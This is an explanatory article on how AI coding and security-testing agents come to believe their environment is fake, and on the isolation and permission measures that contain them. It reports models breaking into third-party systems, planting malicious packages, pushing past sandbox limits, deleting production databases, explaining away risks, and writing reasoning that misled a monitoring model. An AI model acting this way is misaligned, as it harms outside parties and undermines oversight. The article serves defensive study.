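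Real agents can take much longer, because one assumption can explain every sign. After losing its target, the internal research model spent roughly 50,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. A perfect replica would have the same websites and security certificates as the original, so no realistic detail could rule one out. The model had some reason to suspect a replica, since Anthropic notes that security tests often include realistic details. But when the company replayed this part of the record, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

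Training may add to the problem, because many of the environments Claude models train in are simulations. Anthropic suspects that this inclines the models to assume they are in a simulation when unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the website or application was fake, as it was in training. Operators therefore shouldn't count on the tianpan.co post's assumption that an uninformed model will believe it is in production.

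When a model wrongly concludes that its environment isn't real, its written reasoning can also mislead a second model that is monitoring it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

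### Experiments with edited evidence

Anthropic tested what would have stopped the models by restarting them from chosen points in the incident records, after editing what they had just read. Another model simulated the results of any further tool calls, and an automated grader classified what the restarted model did. This design can isolate the effect of one piece of information. But the restarted session already contains a long history of attacks, which may make the model more likely to continue attacking.

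For Mythos 5, the researchers added realistic details, such as certificate information, that pointed to either a real or a simulated internet. Just before the model decided to publish the package, details pointing to a real internet raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. When the researchers instead added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued on its original route to publication, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated registry to use.

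Opus 4.7 already knew that its target was real, so the researchers also tested whether it would respond to information about permission.

| Added to the record | Only read pages or data | Changed data, tried to bypass a login, or scanned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 50% | 17% |
| A production banner stating that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% |
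| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real had almost no effect on Opus 4.7, but a clear prohibition stopped it completely. An accurate "production" label would therefore have done little to stop this model unless it also made clear that production was off limits. The internal research model's behavior depended more on whether it believed the environment was real. When the researchers began its next piece of reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, it backed off in every rerun. It backed off in 14% of reruns with a neutral opening, and in none with a statement that everything was simulated.

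Anthropic also built new simulated challenges in which the only way to find the flag lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system or planting a malicious package, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%, respectively. In every harmful run, the model had expressed the belief that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people in it as bots or actors.

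These results fit the idea that models behave worse when they think nothing is real, but they don't prove it. The models were right that they were in a simulation, and the researchers did not randomly assign the belief. A model's drive to finish the task might also lead it to adopt the belief as an excuse. The rates of bad behaviour are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke it.

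Another set of scenarios, closer to staging work, covered software engineering, data engineering and server administration. A model could not complete the tasks without probing or breaking the limits of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. So models sometimes try to push past limits even when no one has asked them to hack.

### Giving instructions instead of descriptions

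Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to state in every prompt which targets and actions are in scope, and to phrase boundaries as instructions. "You should not access the internet" replaces "You do not have internet access" because an instruction can't turn out to be false. An agent that reads the old wording and then finds a working connection has to decide whether the prompt is wrong or the internet is fake. It can follow the new wording without answering that question.

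Naming the targets is not enough by itself. The British government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and found unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had internet access on purpose, so nobody had misled them about it. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but gave no rules for using the internet. UK AISI says that omission may have contributed to the actions.

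Instructions also have less effect as a session goes on. Anthropic reran sessions in which Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions, adding a reminder near those points that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and 40% when three turns did. In a long coding session, a line at the top of the prompt may therefore have little influence by the time the agent considers a deletion. The harness would have to repeat the boundary just before each risky action rather than rely on the agent to remember it.

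Another reply is that, before deleting anything, the agent should look up the identifier of the database, account or project it has connected to and compare it with the identifier of the intended target. In Grigorev's case, listing the contents of the Terraform state file would have shown the course platform's database among the things to delete. This check would also have caught the error in the Valkey experiments, where the agents had never switched away from the production database. It would have helped Replit's users less in July 2025, because development and production were the same database and the identifiers would have matched.

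The lookup needs a pass-or-fail rule fixed beforehand. The internal research model ran many tests and confirmed that a security certificate exactly matched the genuine one. It still concluded that the internet was a replica, because it was free to interpret the results as it went along. A rule to stop whenever two identifiers differ leaves less to interpret, though an agent that can run the check can also decide to skip it.

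When an agent can't look up whether its target is real, it can treat the target as real. It then doesn't have to estimate the probability, which Mythos 5 did badly. In one case, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. Across the cases where it had admitted some chance of real harm, when asked the same question, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or narrowed its actions only 7% of the time.

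An agent that treats uncertain targets as real also needs a way to stop. In several of the incidents, the model could no longer reach its assigned target, so it could not finish the task honestly. Anthropic reran the internal research model with an added instruction that it could end the task, without penalty, if the environment had failed. In every rerun, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was down. Such an instruction is easy to add, and ordinary coding agents also encounter tasks they cannot finish.

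This caution makes the agent give up more often and ask more questions, including in staging environments where the deletion would have been harmless. Anthropic faced this trade-off when it trained Mythos 5. It trained one version on impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure, and another without those tasks and with a penalty for unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it, but the company now considers removing the tasks a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with more exercises of this kind averaged about 2.8 for the severity of its biased reasoning, against about 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where higher is worse.

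## The view that the runtime should be unable to reach production

Better prompts and training can make an agent less likely to act on a false belief about its environment, while isolation is meant to make that belief harmless. If no path leads from the runtime to production, an agent that would mistake live data for test data cannot reach any live data. Its most destructive command could destroy only the runtime and whatever the operator put there.

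Limits on what the runtime can reach apply to a careful model, a reckless one, and one following an attacker's instructions. They also apply to commands such as `terraform destroy`, which don't name what they delete, because a command can act only on what its process can reach. With these limits in place, people can stop approving every routine step, a benefit OpenAI describes in *Sandbox*, a guide to its coding agent Codex.

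Ensuring that the runtime has no path to production is difficult because a path can have several steps. Operators therefore combine layers of protection, each of which closes some paths and leaves others open.

### Limits on the machine

A Linux program can't access a file or a network card directly. It has to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Most isolation tools work by changing what a process can see or do through the kernel.

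Namespaces give a process its own version of a system resource. In a separate mount namespace, a process sees only the folders that somebody included, so it can't delete a file that has no path there. A separate network namespace starts without any connection to the outside. Control groups, or cgroups, cap how much memory and processor time a group of processes can use. They stop a runaway build from freezing the machine, but they don't stop deletions.

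Linux's system-call filter, seccomp, blocks particular kinds of request to the kernel, such as mounting a disk or reading another program's memory. It can check the type of call and its numeric arguments but not a file path, so it can't allow deletion in one folder and block it in another. Its main use is to reduce the ways a process can attack the kernel.

Bubblewrap is a small program that puts these pieces together. It builds a view of the filesystem in which some folders are writable, some are read-only and the rest are absent, then starts the command inside that view. Landlock, a kernel feature, leaves the process in the ordinary filesystem but lets it give up access to chosen paths before it runs anything risky. As Zhong and colleagues point out, both are awkward to adjust. Bubblewrap sets its view at launch, and a running process can tighten its Landlock rules but never relax them,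 so an agent that later needs another folder has to start again.

A container, such as one made with Docker, combines namespaces, cgroups and filters with a full set of system files, so a program appears to have a machine to itself. Containers on a host share its kernel, and a flaw in it can let a process escape. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, and a process that breaks through it must still get past the virtualisation software underneath. A dedicated virtual machine gives the strongest separation of the options compared in Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, but takes the most effort to set up.

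*AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes an Alibaba Cloud service that gives each agent session its own virtual machine, with a private filesystem, and destroys the machine when the session ends. Nothing an agent breaks or leaves behind can affect the next session. The design is useful, but the paper labels its evaluation data as hypothetical, so it isn't evidence that the design works.

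### Limits between the machine and production

A production database is usually on another machine, so the network matters more than the local disk. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's Linux sandbox runs each shell command in a network namespace with no outside connection. Commands can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested hostname against a list of allowed ones. The list starts empty. Programs that don't support the proxy, including most database drivers, can't connect even to an allowed host.

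The default-deny rule that Piao and colleagues describe protects one customer's agent from another's. It covers inbound connections and connections between sessions, but the request that deleted PocketOS's database was outbound.

Anthropic argues that limits on file access and limits on network access each fail without the other. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out the login keys it finds on disk, and an agent with unrestricted file access could change the files that keep it inside the sandbox and so regain network access.

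Operators can also put staging and production in separate cloud accounts, so that a credential from one doesn't work in the other unless somebody has deliberately linked the two accounts. Railway's environments don't provide this protection against anyone who holds an account token.

The last layer is to keep production credentials out of the runtime. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while a setup script installs software, then removes them before the agent starts. If the script wrote a secret into a settings file, that copy would presumably remain.

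Claude Code can also mask a credential. The agent's commands receive a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real value in requests to approved hosts. Masking keeps the agent from copying or leaking the secret, but the agent can still use it. If PocketOS had masked its Railway token and approved Railway's address, the proxy would have inserted the real token into the deletion request and sent it on.

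### One command through the layers

Suppose an agent working on staging finds a token in the project folder that also works for production. It uses curl to ask the hosting provider to delete the production volume, much as the PocketOS agent did.

| Layer | Effect on the request |
|---|---|
| File limits (mount namespace, Bubblewrap, Landlock) | None, because the token is in a folder the agent needs to read |
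| Cgroups | None; the request uses almost no memory or processor time |
| System-call filter | None, unless it refuses all network calls |
| Container or virtual machine | None by itself; the request doesn't attack the kernel |
| Network denied by default | Stops it, unless the provider's address is on the allowed list |
| Separate cloud accounts | The provider refuses it, because a staging account's token has no rights in production |
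| No production credentials in the runtime | The provider refuses it, because the agent has no valid token to send |

The layers people usually mean by "sandbox" offer almost no protection here. They would be much more effective against a command that wiped the developer's home directory.

Even the network layer may not separate staging from production. A staging task may need the hosting provider's API, and the provider may serve both environments from the same hostname. Claude Code's proxy checks the hostname but, by default, doesn't inspect the encrypted request, so it can't distinguish a staging deletion from a production one. Once somebody has allowed that hostname, only the separate account and the agent's lack of a production credential protect production.

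### What the harnesses do by default

Zhong and colleagues compared shell sandboxing in six coding harnesses. Two enabled a sandbox by default, three left the choice to the user, and one had none. The vendors' documentation and announcements from 2026 show some changes.

| Harness | Default in the study | Vendor documentation and announcements, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off; Bubblewrap available | Still off in October |
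| Codex | On, with Landlock | Still on in May, with Bubblewrap and seccomp |
| OpenCode | No sandbox | Not established |
| Gemini CLI | Off; Docker available | Not established |
| Cursor | On, with Landlock | Still Landlock, plus seccomp, in July |
| VS Code Copilot | Off; Bubblewrap available | New local sandbox in preview in June; default not established |

The study's entry for Codex seems to describe an older version, since OpenAI moved Codex's Linux sandbox to Bubblewrap in version 0.115. By default, Codex can write only in the current workspace and has no network access. Cursor has kept Landlock for files, added seccomp for system calls, and also blocks the network by default.

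In March, GitHub (2026) recommended that Copilot users who turn on automatic approval in Visual Studio Code also use terminal sandboxing. In June, GitHub (2026) released a local sandbox for shell commands in public preview on macOS, Linux and Windows.

The study classed the sandbox as "enabled with fallback" in both harnesses where it was on, meaning that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness offers to rerun it outside. According to a copy of Cursor's documentation on Tech Dev Notes (2026), Cursor now has an Auto-review mode in which a command that can't run in the sandbox goes to a classifier model instead of straight to the user. The classifier can allow the command, have the agent try another approach, or refer the command to the user. Commands on the user's allowlist run immediately, without the sandbox's restrictions.

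Claude Code's sandbox leaves several gaps even when switched on. It covers only shell commands, so the built-in file tools and the separate servers that supply extra tools run outside it. By default, sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. If Bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user has set it to stop instead.

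Other settings can make the fallback less safe. A user who skips all permission prompts also skips the prompt for running a failed command outside the sandbox, and in that mode the proxy lets through hosts that aren't on the allowed list. A rule that always allows curl also allows it outside the sandbox. A developer could therefore turn on the sandbox, add these two settings for convenience, and still have an agent that can repeat the PocketOS request. Stricter settings close each of these gaps, but someone has to know to turn them on.

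### Testing isolation instead of assuming it

A settings file records only what somebody intended an agent to reach, so an operator has to test access from inside the agent's runtime to find out what the agent can reach in practice.

The most direct test is to attempt forbidden connections before the run. A script tries to connect to a public website, the production database, the hosting provider's API and the cloud metadata address (an internal address where a cloud machine can fetch temporary credentials). The run starts only if every attempt fails. In Irregular's tests, trying to load one public web page would have revealed the open connection.

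The script should test IP addresses as well as hostnames, and database connections as well as web requests, because different rules may apply to each. For example, Claude Code's proxy refuses a hostname that resolves only to the metadata address, but other settings control whether a command can use that IP address directly. The script should also include one connection that ought to succeed, because otherwise a broken script could be mistaken for perfect isolation.

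These tests must run where the agent's commands run. Anthropic tells Claude Code users to have the agent run the test commands, because a command that the user types into the session usually runs outside the sandbox and so doesn't test the sandbox. For the same purpose, Codex has a command that runs any program under its sandbox. Anthropic also warns that its standalone sandbox starts with built-in limits when the settings file is missing, so starting without errors doesn't prove that the settings loaded.

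The operator should then list every credential the process can read, in environment variables, the home directory and the project's files, and find out from the issuing service what each one permits. The second step matters as much as the first because Crane's team would have recognised its domain token on such a list and still not known that the token could delete a volume.

Marker resources reveal paths to production that a list of credentials misses. The operator creates something worthless in production, such as a table with one invented row, and checks whether it is visible from inside the staging runtime. If it is, the environment is mislabelled, and the operator has learned this without risking real data. This test would have worked on Replit in July 2025, whereas comparing identifiers would not have. A worthless token that triggers an alarm when used can also serve as a marker, since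 it reveals that an agent has begun trying credentials it found.

During the run, the operator can log outbound traffic at a point the agent can't alter, such as the proxy or a firewall outside the runtime. Any connection to an unexpected address is evidence of a path that the earlier tests missed. Anthropic had to look for such connections afterwards, in transcripts. The first stage of its wider scan searched for public internet and web addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a model to review. A log with an alarm would have taken less work and would have caught the connections during the runs.

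All of this needs repeating after each configuration change, and preferably before each run, because someone may change the configuration without realising it. In the hypothetical company described earlier, the environment became mislabelled when a colleague saved a file.

Passing these tests shows only that the paths somebody thought of are closed, and a capable agent may think of others. Anthropic therefore asks outside evaluators to have the model under test look for weaknesses, first by studying the sandbox's configuration and then by trying to escape. The model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds, people supervise closely, and the attempt should take place without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Because an evaluation can involve thousands of runs, Anthropic recommends doing this at length before the first run.

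### What Anthropic changed in August 2026

That request was among the changes Anthropic announced on 31 August, a month after disclosing its first three incidents. The company wrote that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration, when it needed several.

Outside partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards now use a sandbox without internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model's own API, its keys stay outside the environment, and the partner verifies the configuration before every evaluation. Partners should also confirm that each challenge is solvable, since agents often look for another way to complete it when a target is offline.

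Internally, Anthropic moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation and used unreleased models to look for weaknesses in its virtualisation software. It also deployed a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call before execution, ends the task and alerts a person. A security programme that began in April had already set the company's computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, but it did not cover evaluations, particularly those run by third parties.

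Anthropic also reviewed recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic was reviewing its own systems, but the findings suggest that misconfigurations are a more common problem than broken barriers, even at a company with a large security staff. Tests before each run are good at catching misconfigurations.

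### Disposable copies of production data

Isolation makes testing less realistic. An agent that can't see production may write a migration that works on ten tidy sample rows but fails on a million untidy real ones. This risk tempts teams to connect staging to the live database, but they can test against a disposable copy of the production data instead.

Copying a large database for every task would be slow, so some systems use database branching. A new branch initially shares the original's stored data blocks. When the agent changes a row, the system writes a new block for the branch and leaves the original block unchanged. If an agent changes 2 GB of a 500 GB database, the branch needs roughly 2 GB of extra storage, and deleting the branch removes the agent's changes without affecting production.

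The hosting company Upsun sells a service of this general kind. Upsun says in *The zero-trust agent* (2026) that it can clone a production application in seconds, including its services and data, and restrict an agent to the clone. A person reviews the change before it goes to the live site, and the clone disappears afterwards. Every clone costs money while it exists, though customers can give it fewer resources than production. The post is marketing and contains no measurements of the cloning speed or of how reliably the restriction holds.

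The mechanism would have helped in at least two of the recorded cases. If the Supabase developer had connected the agent to a branch, Prisma would have emptied 22 tables in the branch. If Replit had given each application a separate copy for development, the agent would have deleted only copies of the executives' records.

An exact copy of production has some of production's dangers. Upsun's clones are byte-for-byte copies, so a password stored in a production table would also be in the clone. In the experiments by Kaya and colleagues, agents sometimes used a password they found in a table. The clone also contains customers' real email addresses, so a test job could email them. An agent with network access could leak the data, even though it couldn't delete the original.

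Masking reduces these risks. Before the agent gets the copy, a program replaces names, addresses and secrets with invented values. It uses the same replacement wherever a value occurs, so records that refer to each other still match. Masking makes the copy less realistic, because it may replace the unusual value that triggers a bug. The program can also miss sensitive data, such as passwords that people have typed into comment boxes.

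A successful test on a copy doesn't make the change safe. If a migration drops a column that the company needs, it will run without error on the copy and then drop the same column in production. Isolation postpones the risk until somebody deploys the change, when a reviewer can at least check the result of the trial run.

### Where isolation falls short

Sandboxes interfere with ordinary work. Zhong and colleagues found what they call sandbox misfit in 41 of their 290 reports (14%). Sandboxes blocked test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors. The harness then offered to run the failed command without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, users turned the sandbox off entirely. Each offer is reasonable by itself, because the user wants the build to work and the command is usually harmless.

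People also forget to restore protections they have removed. In one report, a Cursor user switched off a safeguard against deletion so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The 41 reports also include the opposite complaint, that a sandbox allowed too much. An agent must be able to change its project, so it can also delete it, and it can leak any credential in the sandbox. The study's figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. Where the extent of the harm was known, 58% of reports involved harm only within the project folder, which a sandbox with a writable project folder would not have prevented. Another 29% involved system files or the user's other files, which limits on writing would protect. The remaining 13% involved secrets outside the project, which require limits on reading or network access.

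These shares provide little evidence about remote databases, but they show that an agent can destroy a week of uncommitted code even when its sandbox works as designed.

Boundaries can also have flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and got into Hugging Face's production systems. Pirch and colleagues tested four general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and three similar programs, and found that several protections failed against attackers with modest abilities. In all four, the code that restricts file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so it was not isolated from the part most exposed to attack. The researchers left out coding agents, whose environments they consider more tightly controlled, so their results may not apply to Codex or Claude Code.

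A sandboxed agent may also be able to edit the files that define its own limits. Claude Code denies sandboxed commands write access to its settings for this reason. The standalone version for Linux lists protected files only at launch, so it doesn't cover a repository that the agent downloads later. Anthropic advises users to review what an unattended session has created before running any of it.

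Cutting the runtime off from production doesn't work when the task requires access to it. Grigorev could have put his new site in a separate cloud account, but Amazon's engineers couldn't isolate Kiro that way because the agent had to reach the live system it was repairing.

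## The view that agents should hold few rights to change or delete

An agent can work on a live system with a credential that doesn't permit deletion. Diagnosing a fault mostly means reading logs and settings, and adding a web domain doesn't require permission to delete a disk. People who favour limited rights accept that agents will often work on live systems, and they want the service that receives a request to enforce limits on what the agent may do. If a database server doesn't allow a particular account to drop tables, an agent using that account can't drop them, even if it wrongly believes it is working in staging.

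This view applies the security principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the permissions its task requires. Pirch and colleagues extend the principle to agents by comparing an agent to an operating system. The model corresponds to an untrusted user, its tools to system calls, and the runtime to the kernel, which has to approve each request. So the model shouldn't be able to edit its own permissions, just as an ordinary user can't edit the kernel's.

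### Ways to narrow a credential

The simplest narrow credential is a read-only role. In the database PostgreSQL, for example, an account with only the SELECT right can query a table but can't change it. Read access is enough for most diagnosis, but an agent that can read everything may also find the password to an account with more rights. Railway's read-only role accounts for this. According to Railway's *Project Members*, users with this role can't see a project's environment variables, where passwords are usually kept.

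Some services also separate the right to create a resource from the right to delete it. According to the role table in Railway's *Workspaces*, ordinary members of an organisation's workspace can create volumes and services, but only admins can delete them. An agent with a member's rights could build a new staging database but would need an admin to remove it. Other hosts don't make this distinction. Akamai's *Delete a volume* lists `volumes:read_write` as the permission needed for deletion, so an agent allowed to change volumes can also delete them.

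An agent that isn't allowed to delete data can still destroy it by overwriting it. One UPDATE command without a condition replaces a value in every row of a table. Railway's member role also allows changing and deleting variables, so an agent with that role could take down a live service by removing its database password.

Restricting a token to one environment and having it expire quickly limits where and when an agent can do damage. According to Railway's guide to authentication for agents, access tokens expire after one hour if an application obtains them through OAuth, a standard way for users to grant applications limited access. Expiry protects well against the use of old tokens left in forgotten files. It does little about a token the agent is currently using, because a deletion can finish long before the token expires; the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

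Deletion protection is a setting on a resource. While it is on, nobody can delete the resource. It stops an agent only if the agent's credential can't change the setting, because otherwise the agent can turn it off and try again.

Railway lets admins impose some rules of this kind, though not this one. The three workspace-wide policies in Railway's *Guardrails* restrict public domains, public network proxies and the sources from which people may deploy, but not deletion. Railway's *Environment RBAC* describes a feature that comes closer. An admin can mark production as restricted, and other members can then deploy code to it through git but can't access its services or settings. Railway sells this feature only to Enterprise customers, so a small firm like PocketOS might well not have had it.

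### The PocketOS request under Railway's four kinds of access

Whether Railway would have carried out the PocketOS agent's volumeDelete request depends on the credential sent with it. Railway's *Public API* lists four kinds of access: account tokens, workspace tokens, project tokens and OAuth.

| Access | What it covers | Would the request have succeeded? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner may do, in every workspace | Yes, as it did. Probably not if the owner had been only a member of the workspace |
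| Workspace token | Every project in one workspace | Yes, if issued for the workspace that held the production volume |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Apparently yes, if issued for production. It should have failed if issued for staging |
| OAuth | Workspaces or projects that the user picked, at a set level | Only with admin-level access, granted by an admin who had picked the workspace or project that held the volume |

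Abdelwahab confirms that the PocketOS token was an account token, which can do whatever its owner can do. Only admins may delete volumes, so Railway should have refused the same request if an ordinary member had created the token. That conclusion combines two pages of documentation, and nobody has published a test of it.

A workspace token is less safe than its name suggests because it authenticates as the workspace rather than as a person, so limits that admins place on people don't apply to it. Railway's *Access groups* advises customers to treat it as equivalent to admin access.

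The project token is the hardest case. Railway says a token issued for staging can authenticate requests only to staging, and that limit would have saved the database. But *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes*, a September 2026 post by a customer, 0xsikipon, reports that project tokens can create and delete volumes but can't rename them, because the rename request contains only the volume's identifier and Railway therefore has no environment to check against the token's scope. The PocketOS deletion request also contained only an identifier. If project tokens can still delete volumes, Railway must determine the environment in some other way, which the post doesn't explain.

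Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which it defines as a volume in a specific environment. Deleting the volume permanently removes all its data. If a volume has instances in both staging and production, the documentation doesn't make clear what a staging token could delete. A team can check before relying on such a token by using it to try to delete a production volume whose data it doesn't need.

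Under OAuth, the user picks which workspaces or projects to share, and the application requests viewer, member or admin access. According to Railway's *Scopes & User Consent*, that access cannot exceed the user's own role. In the Railway forum thread *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, brezzy1337 asked why a token could create services but not delete them. A Railway employee replied that it must be an OAuth token, which needs admin-level access for deletions, and that personal tokens skip that check. The thread was about services, but the role table lists the same permissions for volumes.

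### Limits on place and limits on action

Abdelwahab writes that the right scope existed for PocketOS, but that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's documentation already listed narrower tokens in January 2026, but it is less clear that any of them suited the task. Crane's team wanted a token to add and remove web domains. In a forum thread, *Railway CLI returns "Unauthorized" on add --repo and domain*, a user called ndegwadavid says that project tokens can't attach custom domains at all. If so, a project token couldn't have done the job. If the user is wrong and the domains belonged to the live site, the token would have needed access to production and could probably have deleted the production volume too.

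Railway's tokens mainly limit where an agent can act, while PocketOS needed a limit on what the agent could do. brezzy1337 asked for tokens restricted to reading, creating or a list of named operations. In August 2026, dimau asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a read-only token to stop an agent from deleting production data. The accepted answer was that Railway has none, and that dimau could instruct the agent to ask permission before doing anything destructive. Viewer access through OAuth is read-only, but a customer has to obtain it through an application and can't create such a token in the dashboard.

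Railway also gives agents a ready-made set of tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside services. Abdelwahab claims that because the tools are predefined, an agent can't "go rogue". However, Railway's hosted MCP server has a tool that passes a free-text request to Railway's own agent, and the documentation lists that tool among the destructive actions to review before approving. The hosted server has no tool for deleting volumes, but a version that runs on the user's machine includes `remove_volume`. An agent that also has a shell isn't confined to these tools.

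### Rules enforced between the model and its tools

If a provider doesn't issue narrow enough credentials, an operator can put a program between the agent and its tools that refuses calls outside a written policy. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built and tested such a program, called Progent. A Progent policy is a list of rules in JSON Schema, a standard format for describing what structured data may contain. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the arguments, such as an exact value, a list of values or a text pattern.

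A policy for an agent cleaning up staging might look like this, in simplified notation:

```
allow  list_volumes
allow  delete_volume  when volume_id in ["vol-stg-1", "vol-stg-2"]
```

Suppose the agent calls `delete_volume` with the identifier `vol-prod-1`. Progent checks the rules for that tool, starting with those that forbid calls. The only rule here doesn't match, so Progent blocks the call, as it does any call that no rule allows. It can then end the run, ask the user, or return an error to the agent. The decision doesn't involve a model, so the same call always gets the same result.

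The example lists identifiers because, like the real volumeDelete request, the hypothetical tool doesn't take an environment name. Whoever writes the list must therefore know which volumes belong to staging. If they include a production volume by mistake, Progent will allow it to be deleted every time.

Writing a policy for every task would be laborious, so Progent has a language model write the first one from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. A new policy takes effect automatically only if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. To check this, an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, searches for a call that the new policy allows and the old one blocks. If it finds one, the change is an expansion and needs approval. Dropping `vol-stg-2` from the list above would take effect at once,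 but adding `vol-prod-1` would need approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In AgentDojo, agents handle banking, Slack messages, travel bookings and office work. ASB has ten other scenarios. The researchers used GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded |
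|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defence | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo, first policy only, never updated | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, updates with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion | 0% |
| ASB, no defence | 70.3% |
| ASB, updates with every expansion approved automatically | 3.9% |

The agents completed about as many of their legitimate tasks as before. The 1.0% and 3.9% figures come from runs in which every policy expansion was approved, so they show how well GPT-4o wrote policies and provide little evidence about the solver's guarantee. Reviewing expansions would have added little work, since they made up only 6% of policy updates. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

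These tests don't measure accidental deletion. An injected instruction usually has nothing to do with the user's task, so a policy derived from the task will probably exclude it. The same reasoning suggests that Progent could have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because a routine staging job didn't call for deleting volumes. It would have helped Grigorev less. He had asked the agent to delete duplicate resources, so a policy might well have allowed `terraform destroy`, which doesn't name its targets. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that uses only actions the task requires, and it couldn't stop a mistake of that kind either.

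Rules on tool calls are also harder to apply to coding agents. Email and banking tools have separate arguments for a recipient or an amount, which rules can check. A shell tool has one argument, the command text, so a rule has to recognise a deletion inside it, as command filters do. Progent is easier to install as a proxy, which needs no changes to the agent's code, but the proxy doesn't cover tools built into the harness, which usually include the shell. To cover those tools, a developer would have to add Progent to the harness itself.

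*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people often make mistakes when writing them by hand. It also warns that hostile text in a tool's result could lead the update step to relax the policy. This warning seems to concern an earlier version of Progent. In the version with the solver, relaxing the policy requires approval, though an operator who approves everything automatically loses that protection. The objection about policy errors still applies. Progent's fixed general policy, which a person writes once and no task policy can override, is a partial remedy. An operator could use it to forbid deletion of the few most important production resources and let a model write the other rules.

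### Tools that check their target

The tool itself can also block dangerous operations. Prisma 8, which Madden announced two days after the Supabase deletion, removes some operations and checks the database before running others. Madden is describing his own company's product, just as the account of Railway's access levels comes mostly from Railway. He reports no tests, but he gives enough detail to work out what the checks would and wouldn't catch.

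Earlier versions of Prisma had a reset command that wiped the database, and their error messages sometimes suggested it. Prisma 8 has no such command and no shadow database. It records the tables, fields and indexes an application needs in a contract, and plans a migration by comparing two versions of the contract without connecting to any database. The Supabase agent put a live database's address where Prisma expected that of a disposable shadow database, and Prisma 8 has no setting for that address.

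Prisma 8's `db update` command, meant for quick changes during development, stops if a change would destroy data. When no person is at the keyboard, it returns a list of the destructive operations. The flag `-y` accepts only the operations in the current plan, such as dropping one particular column, whereas the older flag `--accept-data-loss` accepted any loss the command caused. The narrower scope limits the damage, but an agent can add `-y` without a person's approval.

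Each Prisma 8 database also contains a marker that records which version of the contract the database currently matches. Every migration specifies the version it starts from and the version it produces, and it runs only on a database at that starting version. Prisma also checks individual steps. Before adding a `phone` column, it confirms that the column is missing, and afterwards that the column exists. If the later check fails, Prisma abandons the migration and leaves the database as it was.

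Suppose an agent is working on staging, which is at version 7, and writes a migration to version 8 that drops a column called `fax`. The project's settings file wrongly contains the address of production.

- If production is at version 5, Prisma reads the marker, finds that the migration starts from 7, and stops before changing anything.
- If production is also at version 7, the marker matches. The `fax` column exists, so the first check passes. Prisma drops it, confirms that it is gone, and reports success. The company has lost whatever was in that column.

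Madden's claim that a wrong connection string always ends in a refusal is too strong, because the marker identifies only a version, and staging and production normally have the same one. Teams usually try a migration in staging before they run it in production, so production is typically still at the migration's starting version while the agent is testing. The marker helps only after staging has moved ahead. For example, a migration from version 8 to version 9 would fail the check if it were sent to a production database at version 7.

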